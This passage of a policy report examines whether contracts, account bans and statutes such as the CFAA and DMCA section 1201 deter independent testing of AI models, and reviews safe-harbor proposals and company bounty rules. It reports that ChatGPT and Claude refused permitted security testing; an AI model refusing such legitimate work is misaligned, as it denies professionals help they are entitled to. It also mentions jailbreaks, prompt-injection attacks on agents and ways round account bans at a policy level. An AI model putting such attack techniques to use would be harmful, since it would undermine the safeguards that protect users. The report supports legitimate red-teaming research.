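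None of the three intervals includes zero, so each warning on its own appears to deter some researchers. But real testers usually face the company's terms already, so to learn whether an exemption from section 1201 would help them, the experimenters should compare the group that read both warnings with the group that read only about the terms. Completion is 6 points higher without the statutory warning, with an interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment cannot show whether the exemption would help, even though the statutory warning has a clear effect on its own. The experimenters would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference.

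A larger experiment could distinguish several patterns, shown here with invented completion rates:

| No threat | Terms | Statute | Both | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | Only the terms deter research, so an exemption from the statute would not help. |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | Only the statute deters research, so changing the terms would not help. |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Either threat is enough, so removing just one would not help. |
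| 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | Each threat adds to the other, so removing one would restore half the lost projects. |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | Only the combination deters research, so removing either threat would restore all the lost projects. |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Neither threat changes what researchers say they would do. |

When either threat alone would be enough to deter a researcher, NTIA's test would probably count the statute as a cause, but the Register's would not.

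The experiment would also be limited because people do not always do what they say they will in a survey, and agreeing to an imaginary project carries no risk. Participants in the no-threat group might already fear legal action, which would make the warnings' effect look smaller than it is. The terms warning combines a ban with the threat of a lawsuit, so separating their effects would require more groups. The results also could not be used to decide between Schauer's and Penney's explanations, because people also learn from a legal warning what others consider acceptable. To investigate this, the experimenters could vary the size of the penalty and, separately, how many colleagues participants are told do such work.

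### Studies of real policy changes

Researchers can avoid relying on imaginary projects by studying what people did before and after a real event. Penney's Wikipedia study did this by tracking monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views were 19.5% lower after the Snowden leaks of June 2013. With the Hamas article excluded as an outlier, views immediately fell by about 694,000, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 68,000 a month.

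Penney also checked three groups of less sensitive articles and found no statistically significant drop in June 2013. The comparison with 34 articles on infrastructure is useful because their estimated drop was only about 13,000 views. The comparison with 26 popular articles is much weaker. Their estimated drop was 1.7 million views, but the numbers varied too much for Penney to tell whether the drop was real.

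A similar study of AI testing could count publications before and after the Justice Department announced its policy on security research in May 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, which gave researchers a popular new product to test, so a rise in publications could reflect the new product rather than the policy.

When a contract changes but the statutes do not, a comparison group can help show whether the contract had discouraged research. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 license relaxed the earlier ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. If researchers then began training more grading models on Llama's outputs, but not on the outputs of models from companies that kept their bans, the old license had probably discouraged them. But Llama 3.1 was also a better model, so some researchers may have switched to it for that reason.

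The copyright exemption for text and data mining is the opposite case, because it lifted a statutory ban but left library contracts in place. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Recommends Renewal of the Existing Text Data Mining Exemptions* (2023) reported that the Office found researchers "actively relying" on it and cited one such project. ARL also credits the exemption with enabling research projects and new methods. However, both groups supported renewal, and a list of projects does not show how many would have happened anyway. Even if a count found no increase in projects, the statute could still have been a barrier, because library contracts may have kept researchers from using the exemption.

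An AI company could best test for a chilling effect by assigning legal protection at random. It could accept 400 qualified applicants, give them all the same access, and promise a randomly chosen half in writing that it would not sue them. Independent researchers could then compare how many projects each group finished and published. The company would have to agree to an experiment that might embarrass it, and people who had already given up testing because of the legal risk might never apply.

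## What surveys and cases show about deterrence

Fear of legal action has led some security researchers to drop projects or keep their findings to themselves. Most of the evidence for this concerns ordinary software, and much of it comes from people who volunteered to talk about legal trouble. The evidence about AI systems is thinner, consisting of a few cases, an open letter and researchers' own accounts. It points more often to companies closing accounts than to any statute, though one tester said that section 1201 had made him stop.

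### Early surveys of security researchers

In 2015 NTIA brought together companies, researchers and campaigners to study how people report software flaws. Volunteers from this group surveyed 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States, for NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). They advertised the survey through the press, social media, personal contacts and industry associations, and expected it to reach mostly people who had already dealt with the subject.

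Sixty percent of the researchers surveyed chose the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw. Even so, 92% generally coordinated with the vendor or a third party, and only 4% typically told nobody about the flaws they found. The question about hesitation did not mention a particular law. It was about flaws the researchers had already found, so the answers do not show whether anyone had avoided testing a product.

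In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked about tests that researchers had decided not to run. They wrote to 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about software flaws and received 110 usable responses from researchers. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not the law, so people with a legal grievance had no special reason to reply.

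Respondents moved a slider to show whether each of five obstacles had led them not to study a target. One was legal concerns. The survey included the other four, such as a lack of time or computing power, for comparison and to avoid hinting at the answer. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a target, and respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles. But 40 of the 110 respondents strongly disagreed that legal concerns had ever stopped them.

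About half of respondents had feared legal action at some point, and 52.7% of those, or about 26% of the whole sample, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. More than 15 described giving up on a target. Another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court.

These numbers are less exact than they look, partly because only 8% of the people invited are in the final sample. If nobody else on the list had ever avoided a target for legal reasons, the true share would be about 3% instead of 38%. That assumption is extreme, particularly as the invitation did not reveal the subject, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who did not answer. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept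 them from a target.

The survey results do not distinguish legal threats based on contracts from those based on statutes, because the questions covered cease-and-desist letters and lawsuits in general. In the comments, one person described emails that cited a software license, and another described a threat of arrest under the CFAA.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also arranged for four researchers to ask 75 companies for permission to test their products. Of the 53 companies whose responses they could analyze, 15 agreed. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. One company declined to "waive the rights afforded to Company" under the DMCA. Mentioning the DMCA in the request made no statistically significant difference to the results.

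Three other researchers had agreed to send requests and then withdrew. Two feared retribution from companies that they dealt with regularly and that funded some of their work. A manufacturer can therefore discourage a test without relying on contract terms or a statute.

### Terms of service and the fear of prosecution

In 2018, Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, interviewed twenty security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. They asked the first few to suggest others, which is a good way to reach people who value their privacy but tends to produce a sample of people who know each other. Interviewees could also describe what had happened to colleagues, so two of them may have described the same incident.

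Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reported that nearly half of the study's participants said the DMCA posed a significant legal risk to their work. Most of those who raised the DMCA could tell when a project might involve it, but few were confident about what it allowed. At least one said this uncertainty had discouraged such projects.

Some interviewees avoided any product that required them to accept terms of service, because they thought breaking the terms could lead to prosecution under the CFAA. Others considered such terms unenforceable and carried on.

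*Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime*, from the think tank New America, explains that the think tank's Open Technology Institute limited which products it tested and which findings it published because of possible penalties under the CFAA and DMCA. The institute was more concerned because many products came with terms that threatened violators with lawsuits or referral to prosecutors.

In 2018 that fear had a legal basis, but the Supreme Court removed most of that basis in *Van Buren* in 2021. CDT's interviews are therefore good evidence that the CFAA deterred some researchers before 2021, but weak evidence that it deters AI testers now.

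### Studies from 2026

In the most detailed recent study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal difficulty. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026 and took 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research.

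Their participants had abandoned projects, withdrawn conference talks and avoided whole areas of research. Some kept the flaws they found secret because they feared the consequences of reporting them. Three said strangers had offered them large sums for the flaws they had kept secret.

Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that contract law was "by far" the legal risk participants mentioned most often. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. This is the clearest ranking of contracts against statutes in any of the studies.

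The ranking counts how often people brought up a risk, not how many projects each risk ended, and terms of service come up often because so much research might break them. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that their data do not support numerical comparisons. The two studies interviewed different groups, and many of the incidents in the newer study happened before 2021. They are therefore weak evidence that researchers' worries shifted from statutes in 2018 to contracts by 2026, as one would expect after *Van Buren*.

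Park and Thomas also recruited people because they had faced legal risk. In the recruitment notice, *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park welcomed good and bad experiences, including cases where someone had only "had to think seriously about legal risks". This sample suits a study of how legal risk affects people, but it cannot be used to estimate how common the experience is. Researchers who had never thought about the law had no reason to come forward, and there may be many of them. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, many academics "simply do not consider the legal risk", or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it.

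*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reported higher numbers from a pilot survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, which ran for four weeks from December 2025. Anyone could respond, and the announcement said that the survey was about threats. About half of the respondents had received a legal threat, although the results also give the figure as 69%. The two figures are consistent if 69% refers only to the 86 people who reported a threat of any kind. In that case, about 59 people would have received a legal threat, or 53% of the full sample.

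The rise from 22% in 2017 to about half in 2026 does not establish a trend, because Gamero-Garrido and colleagues did not mention legal threats in their invitation, while Doe and Whittaker advertised for people to describe such threats.

Of the respondents who had received a legal threat, 73% consulted a lawyer and 63% did not retract or change their work. Some who did retract said that their employer had decided to do so to avoid a lawsuit, or that they had no lawyer or employer to support them. Forty-four percent of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, but that question covered threats from criminals as well as legal threats.

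### How often companies threaten researchers

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys reports of software flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Sabens, who worked there, handled about 3,500 disclosures before a vendor first contacted ZDI's lawyers (*Of ISOs and Attorneys*, 2019). Such figures are rare, and surveys of researchers cannot show how risky a single report is because they do not count the reports that caused no trouble.

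If the rule of three applies, the risk of a legal threat was below about 1 in 1,000 for each disclosure. This can be consistent with the finding that 22% of researchers had received a threat, because the risk adds up over many disclosures. Someone who reported 200 flaws over a career, with a 1 in 1,000 risk each time, would have an 18% chance of receiving at least one threat.

ZDI's experience probably understates the risk to people working alone, because ZDI is an established organization that has lawyers and deals with vendors repeatedly. A lawyer who represents researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that a lawyer's involvement can be enough to end a dispute. An independent tester who receives the same letter may not be able to afford a lawyer.

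*Research Threats*, disclose.io's list of legal action against security researchers, has the opposite problem because it does not show how many researchers reported flaws without facing legal action. In one case on the list, a court fined a programmer in Germany €3,000 in January 2024 after he found a flaw while analyzing software for a customer. In another, a city sued a researcher for invasion of privacy and negligence, among other claims, after a ransomware attack. These cases show that the danger is real and that it can come from laws other than the CFAA and section 1201.

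### What AI researchers have reported

Longpre and colleagues collected AI researchers' experiences in a table of six themes, which they drew from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. The table does not include the number of people or incidents, so it cannot show how common each experience was.

Several of the themes describe how researchers change their work. They may choose mild attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more revealing, because they don't know how a company will react. Some share results only with close contacts. Many wait until someone else has published a similar test and then copy its limits, as Penney's theory of chilling effects predicts.

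Most of these reports concern terms of service, and the penalty researchers mention most is losing an account. An AI researcher may use the same account for several projects, so a ban over one test can stop the others. Longpre and colleagues also mention fear of lawsuits, but they do not identify a project that anyone dropped because of the CFAA or section 1201.

More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter that made similar complaints. They agreed that legal risk was discouraging research, but they could sign without having experienced this themselves, and the letter did not record how many people disagreed. It also asked for better protection, so some people may have signed because they supported that request.

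Supporters of the letter differed on which legal risk it addressed. At the April 2024 hearing, Longpre said that researchers feared liability for breaking terms of service, bypassing guardrails or opening new accounts after a ban (transcript in U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024)). Four months later, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers read the letter's complaint about missing legal protection as referring to section 1201, "among other things". The letter therefore cannot show which rule worried its signatories.

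### Three individual cases

The *Masterkey* study is the best evidence that researchers changed an AI project, because they recorded the change in the paper and not in a later petition. They wrote that they "only conducted a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of suspension after repeated jailbreak attempts. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers cited the sentence as an example of a digital lock that had hindered research. But the researchers described a company's technical limits and its power to close accounts, and they mentioned no statute. They also completed the study and presented it at a major security conference in February 2024.

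Midjourney closed Reid Southen's account after he reported that its image generator readily reproduced copyrighted images, and then closed the accounts he opened to replace it. The academics who supported the exemption described what appears to be this case without naming him. They added that the company had changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

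Midjourney's bans cut off Southen's accounts but did not at first deter him, since he kept opening new ones and published his findings. The warning in the company's contract concerned infringement rather than circumvention. The academics presented the case as a reason for an exemption from section 1201, but nothing in their description suggests that Midjourney had invoked that law.

Tim Boucher's *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming* describes a ban, an abandoned test and a stated fear, which resulted from different rules. Boucher writes that he found an image generator that would reliably produce nude images of people, although the company prohibited them. The company had no bug bounty or private way to report the problem, so he published his findings, knowing that this might break the terms of service.

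Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, without explanation or any way to appeal. A second journalist then found the flaw was still there.

Boucher had not known that the DMCA might apply to his work, and he wrote that he would not have published if he had. After learning about it, he decided not to open a second account to check whether the company had fixed the problem. He also became "extremely reluctant" to test other AI systems. The company used its control of the service to ban him, but he attributed his decision not to retest to section 1201 of the DMCA.

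Boucher's case is the strongest evidence that section 1201 has deterred an AI tester, because he gave up a specific test for fear of that law. It also separates the effects of the contract and the statute better than the other cases do, since Boucher was willing to risk breaching the contract but not violating the statute. The Register later concluded that opening a new account is not circumvention. If she was right, the company would have lost a section 1201 claim against him.

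However, Boucher wrote the statement with the Hacking Policy Council, which was asking for an exemption, and he could only guess what he would have done if he had known the law better. He may also have been less willing to risk a second ban than the first.

Boucher and Southen both lost their accounts after their findings became public, not while they were testing. According to Gizmodo, CDT found the same pattern in ordinary security research, where nearly every documented case of mistreatment involved disclosure. Publicity may be how a company learns about a test. But in Boucher's case the company acted when an article appeared, even though a company that mainly wanted to stop dangerous prompts would have had reason to act when it received them.

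### Evidence about AI testing from 2025 and 2026

The restrictions were still in force in late 2025. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of that November. It found that the rules varied widely in strictness and specificity, and it identified complications for both security researchers and social scientists. The comparison shows what testers had to be concerned about, but not whether those concerns changed anyone's plans.

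It is unconfirmed how many good-faith testers lost accounts, received legal threats or published without penalty in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's figures on banned accounts do not separate testers from other users. OpenEvidence's suits show that an AI company will sue over prompts, but the defendants were its competitors.

Security researchers have also complained that AI models refuse to help them test other software. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article based on TechCrunch reporting, describes professionals whose requests ChatGPT and Claude blocked even when they had the software owner's permission. Some switched to open models on their own machines. Others used AI only for preparatory work and did not mind the filters.

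An AI model's refusal to help with security research is a different problem from the deterrence of AI testing. A researcher who asks Claude to examine a phone's software is using Claude as a tool, and a refusal stops her, not fear of a lawsuit or a ban. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) calls such refusals a "chilling effect". It warns that new state laws on AI safety could make developers more cautious, but acknowledges that the bills create no liability for researchers and that their effect on filters is an inference. Counting complaints about refusals as evidence of deterrence would overstate the legal threat to AI testers.

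### How independent the AI evidence is

The AI evidence is narrower than it looks, because much of it comes from overlapping groups of people rather than independent ones. Southen co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which cites an article he wrote with Gary Marcus as its evidence that companies suspend researchers without warning. Academics who worked on that paper also supported the exemption, and their comment described a ban that matches his. The open letter endorsed the same paper.

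Most of these people also wanted the rules changed. Their accounts may still be true, since people harmed by a rule are often the first to campaign against it. But none of this evidence comes from a survey like the one by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, whose invitation did not reveal an interest in the law.

Banned testers also have a hard time proving why they lost their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven AI companies in early 2024, and none fully met the reviewers' standard for explaining enforcement decisions to users. Boucher had to infer the reason for his suspension from its timing.

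### Research that people publish anyway

By March 2024, outside researchers had published a large body of work on flaws in released AI systems. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 such papers and note that the terms of popular systems prohibited many of the techniques used. Some of the group, including Zheng-Xin Yong and Patrick Chao, had published such work themselves. Terms of service had not stopped academic research on jailbreaks, including research by some of the people who complained about the terms.

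This is good evidence that legal risk does not prevent most adversarial testing. It is much weaker evidence that nobody is deterred. A published paper also does not show whether its authors later lost their accounts.

The number of papers also cannot show which subjects researchers avoided. If they chose text over images because they feared a ban, they would still publish, and the total might not fall. The total also would not show whether researchers had waited a year for someone else to go first.

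### Contracts or statutes

| Evidence | What it documents | Which rule it points to |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA survey | Hesitation about reporting flaws | Cannot tell |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Avoided targets, changed projects and legal threats | Cannot tell |
| CDT interviews | Avoided products and stated fears | The DMCA, and the CFAA through terms of service |
| Park and Thomas | Abandoned projects and withheld findings | Contracts most often, then the CFAA and DMCA |
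| Doe and Whittaker | Legal threats and some retractions | Cannot tell |
| Longpre and colleagues | Stated fears and changed choices | Mostly terms of service |
| Open letter | A stated fear | Cannot tell |
| *Masterkey* | A smaller experiment | Account suspensions and rate limits |
| Southen | Repeated bans | Terms of service and the company's control of accounts |
| Boucher | A ban, an abandoned retest and a stated fear | The company's control for the ban; section 1201 for the rest |

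The evidence that contracts and companies' control of accounts hinder AI testing is stronger than the evidence that statutory liability does. *Masterkey*, Southen's bans, and most of the experiences that Longpre and colleagues describe support this conclusion. Park and Thomas's interviews also support it, although they were not specifically about AI.

The evidence that section 1201 deters AI testing comes mainly from Boucher. One credible account shows that the statute can deter an AI tester, but not that it often does. The evidence that the CFAA deters AI testing is even weaker, because it comes largely from people who tested ordinary software before *Van Buren*.

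The 2016 and 2017 surveys' figures on legal fear are also a poor guide to AI testing because neither survey covered losing an account, the risk that AI testers mention most.

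## Which remedies remove which barrier

Developers can promise not to sue testers or close their accounts, and legislatures can change the statutes that testers might violate. The protections that developers and governments have adopted so far mostly cover security research, and few stop a company from closing a tester's account.

### The two safe harbors proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or restrict an account because of that research. Both promises would cover any model behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, so a tester could look for racist jokes as well as security flaws.

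In return, the tester would follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and how to report what they find. She would have to avoid disrupting the service, and if she came across someone else's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. The company could not be the only judge of her good faith, so if it sued anyway, she could show a court that she had followed the rules.

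The technical safe harbor is worded less strictly. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had penalized by mistake. It would also agree not to use the chance that results might hurt its interests as a reason to limit research. Anthropic's clause on "reputational harms" would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

To help companies tell researchers from attackers, Longpre and colleagues sketched a system of registration and appeals:

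1. Before starting, the researcher registers her name, institution, API key, timetable, and the sensitive topics she expects to test.
2. If the company's software flags her account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts fit her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
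4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend her and explain why to her institution or supervisor. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

A company could also let universities and nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

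### The audit of seven companies

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. None had a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no legal safe harbor, and Anthropic's and Meta's covered only security research.

OpenAI came closest to the proposed safe harbor. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its promise to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the reviewers still found the scope unclear. Cohere had no safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if testers immediately reported any prohibited outputs and used them only to document the results.

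The companies did less to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. These processes had not prevented suspensions. The reviewers knew of suspensions over public interest research at all three companies and at Anthropic, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The audit is now dated. Anthropic, for example, has since begun to publish figures on appeals. But Stanford HAI repeated the audit's main finding in February 2025, reporting that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities."

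### Shared reporting rules and HackerOne's framework

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and each company has its own reporting form, rules and definition of a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Longpre, proposed three changes. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbor. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

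These changes would help people who don't know where to send a report or whether they may send one. Boucher, for example, might have reported his findings privately instead of publishing them. But a better reporting system protects a tester's account only if the developer also promises not to close it.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard promise on January 20, 2026, and cites the paper as one of the sources for it. A company that adopts the promise treats good-faith AI research as authorized, does not take legal action over it, and grants a limited exemption from its terms of service (HackerOne (2026)). The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized research. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls.

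HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance corrects two weaknesses of earlier promises. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and both sides should look to common practice if they disagree. A company also cannot withdraw the protection retroactively after a dispute begins. The guidance explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

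Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI framework, whereas its older promise for conventional security research is on by default for new customers. Adopting the framework does not add anything to the list of systems that outsiders may test, so a company could display the AI badge while leaving its main chatbot off the list. HackerOne's descriptions of the framework mention legal action and terms of service, but not keeping a tester's account open.

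### What developers promise now

In the rules of its public bug bounty, dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith work to find and disclose vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, so the promise covers little AI testing. Anthropic also decides, "in our sole determination", whether a researcher acted in good faith. The rules do not mention account suspensions.

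Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Both documents invite people to report jailbreaks by email. A tester who does so tells the company that she has probably broken its usage policy, with no clear promise that it will not act on that information.

Anthropic also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, as the exemption from section 1201 once did. A researcher whose test violated an obscure state law could therefore lose the promise. Anthropic does protect researchers from later rule changes, because the policy in force when they disclose a vulnerability continues to apply.

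OpenAI has made a broader promise, but whether it is still in force is unconfirmed. In July 2024, its security bounty rules offered safe harbor for "model issues research" conducted under the policy, even though jailbreaks earned no reward (OpenAI). Those rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement. If both provisions still apply, they could protect a tester from the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy.

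In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts ways of evading an account ban and attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only make a model use rude language. OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. The announcement contains no legal promise, but SecurityWeek reported that the program follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

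A biased answer is unlikely to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. A model's tendency to score some applicants two points lower can harm people, but it rarely has the kind of discrete fix that OpenAI wants.

Google launched a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that it does not cover problems with the content of a model's answers. Google had earlier decided to exclude jailbreaks. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session and that it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

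These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they do not justify keeping the right to sue or suspend people who report jailbreaks. A company can refuse to pay for a kind of research and still promise to protect it, as OpenAI did in its 2024 rules.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes one of the more complete promises to researchers who test conventional software. It treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorized under the CFAA and the DMCA, grants a limited exemption from its site policies, and will not report good-faith violations to the police. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft makes the same promise for its AI models, or what Google, Meta and xAI promised AI testers in late 2026. It is also unconfirmed whether any leading developer has adopted HackerOne's AI framework, although Anthropic is a HackerOne customer.

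### Whom a promise binds

A court can hold a company to its promise. A tester who joins a bounty program and follows its rules may have a contract with the company. Even without one, California courts can enforce a promise if the company should have expected people to rely on it and a tester was harmed by doing so. A promise that depends on the company's "sole determination" is harder to enforce. California law generally requires a company to use that discretion honestly, but the tester would have to show that it had not.

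A company's permission does not bind prosecutors, but it makes their case harder. To prove unauthorized access under the CFAA, they would have to persuade a jury that a tester lacked authorization even though the company had published a statement granting it. The statement would help the tester less if she had gone beyond the listed systems or read another customer's data.

Third parties, such as an artist whose work the model reproduces, also keep their claims against the researcher. Under the wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company would "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. That could help the researcher's defense, but the company would not have to pay for her lawyer.

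### Outside testers and hired auditors

A company that hires an auditor gives it permission in a contract, so the auditor rarely needs a safe harbor. The company also usually supplies the access, often including access that the public never gets. Anthropic, for example, has worked with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities.

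Bounties that require an application fall between a hired audit and independent testing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of questions. The program focuses mainly on harmful biological information. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

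OpenAI similarly requires researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they can join its *Bio Bug Bounty*. It also chooses the members of its Red Teaming Network and decides which to use for each project. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Company-run testing programs can find dangerous flaws that outsiders would miss or could not safely publish. But the company chooses the question, the tester and often the publication date. A sociologist studying whether a chatbot discriminates against Black job applicants would not fit into a program about biological weapons. A law requiring developers to hire auditors would not help her either, because it would give rights only to the auditors.

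### Protection in European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defense for public-interest research. As in the United States, permission from whoever controls the computer makes access lawful, so a developer's promise can help. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. It is unconfirmed whether the government has introduced a bill to create one. The separate scheme for authorized testing of illegal content does not change the act.

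Belgium has protected security researchers since February 2023. A researcher may look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if she has no intent to cause harm, does only what is necessary and proportionate, and promptly reports what she finds to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. She also needs the center's agreement before publishing her findings. Belgium kept the protection when it rewrote its cybersecurity law in 2024. The protection applies to systems in Belgium, so it is of limited use to a researcher testing a chatbot that runs on American servers.

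Portugal created a similar protection in December 2025. The researcher's only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek financial gain beyond her normal pay, and she must report promptly to the system's owner and the national authority. The law rules out methods such as phishing, installing malware and overloading a service. She must keep data confidential and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed.

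Latvia may follow. Its defense ministry published a draft law on July 29, 2026, that would let researchers probe systems run by essential services and other regulated organizations, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io. Researchers could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery".

All three countries' rules are about vulnerabilities in computer systems, so they probably do not cover tests for bias. They also do not require a company to keep serving someone who has tested its product.

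The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a technical safe harbor. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which pose what the act calls systemic risk. Developers that sign this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models and to publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators.

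Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's model safety bounty, by contrast, sets no date after which a participant may publish.

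The code protects only the evaluators a developer has accepted. It focuses on a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a bias auditor may not qualify for protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Proposals in the United States

Most proposals for changing federal law address either the CFAA or AI research specifically. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) argues for reforming the CFAA because court rulings and the Justice Department's charging policy have left gaps. One gap comes from *Power Ventures*, which lets a company invoke the statute against someone it has individually told to stop. Closing it would help a banned tester who opens a new account.

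HackerOne has asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's charging policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy has helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." New guidance would not stop private lawsuits.

Around 2024, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress protect research on generative AI through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill designed to give approved researchers access to social media companies' data. Adding AI to the bill could address both liability and access, while changing the CFAA alone would not address access. It is unconfirmed whether any member of Congress has taken up the idea.

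On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets approved companies conduct offensive cyber operations against criminals. The memorandum left the CFAA unchanged, as a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out, and it did not help people who test AI models.

None of the ten state bills on advanced AI that disclose.io reviewed in August 2026 contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*). The bills, which came from seven legislatures, require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and some require audits. Versions had become law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York by the time of the review.

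A safe harbor of that kind might stop a developer from treating a security professional's request as misuse, but it would not protect someone who tests the AI model itself. Connecticut's law comes closest to such a safe harbor. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds the authorization granted, and that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test does not count as one. The developer can still refuse to help with the test.

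### Remedies compared with barriers

Two of the seven remedies in the table do not exist in US federal law: a research defense to the CFAA, and a statute that would bar developers from suing or suspending good-faith testers. The table assumes that each remedy covers the subject of the research, though many existing remedies do not.

| Remedy | Suspension | Contract suit | CFAA | Section 1201 | Illegal content |
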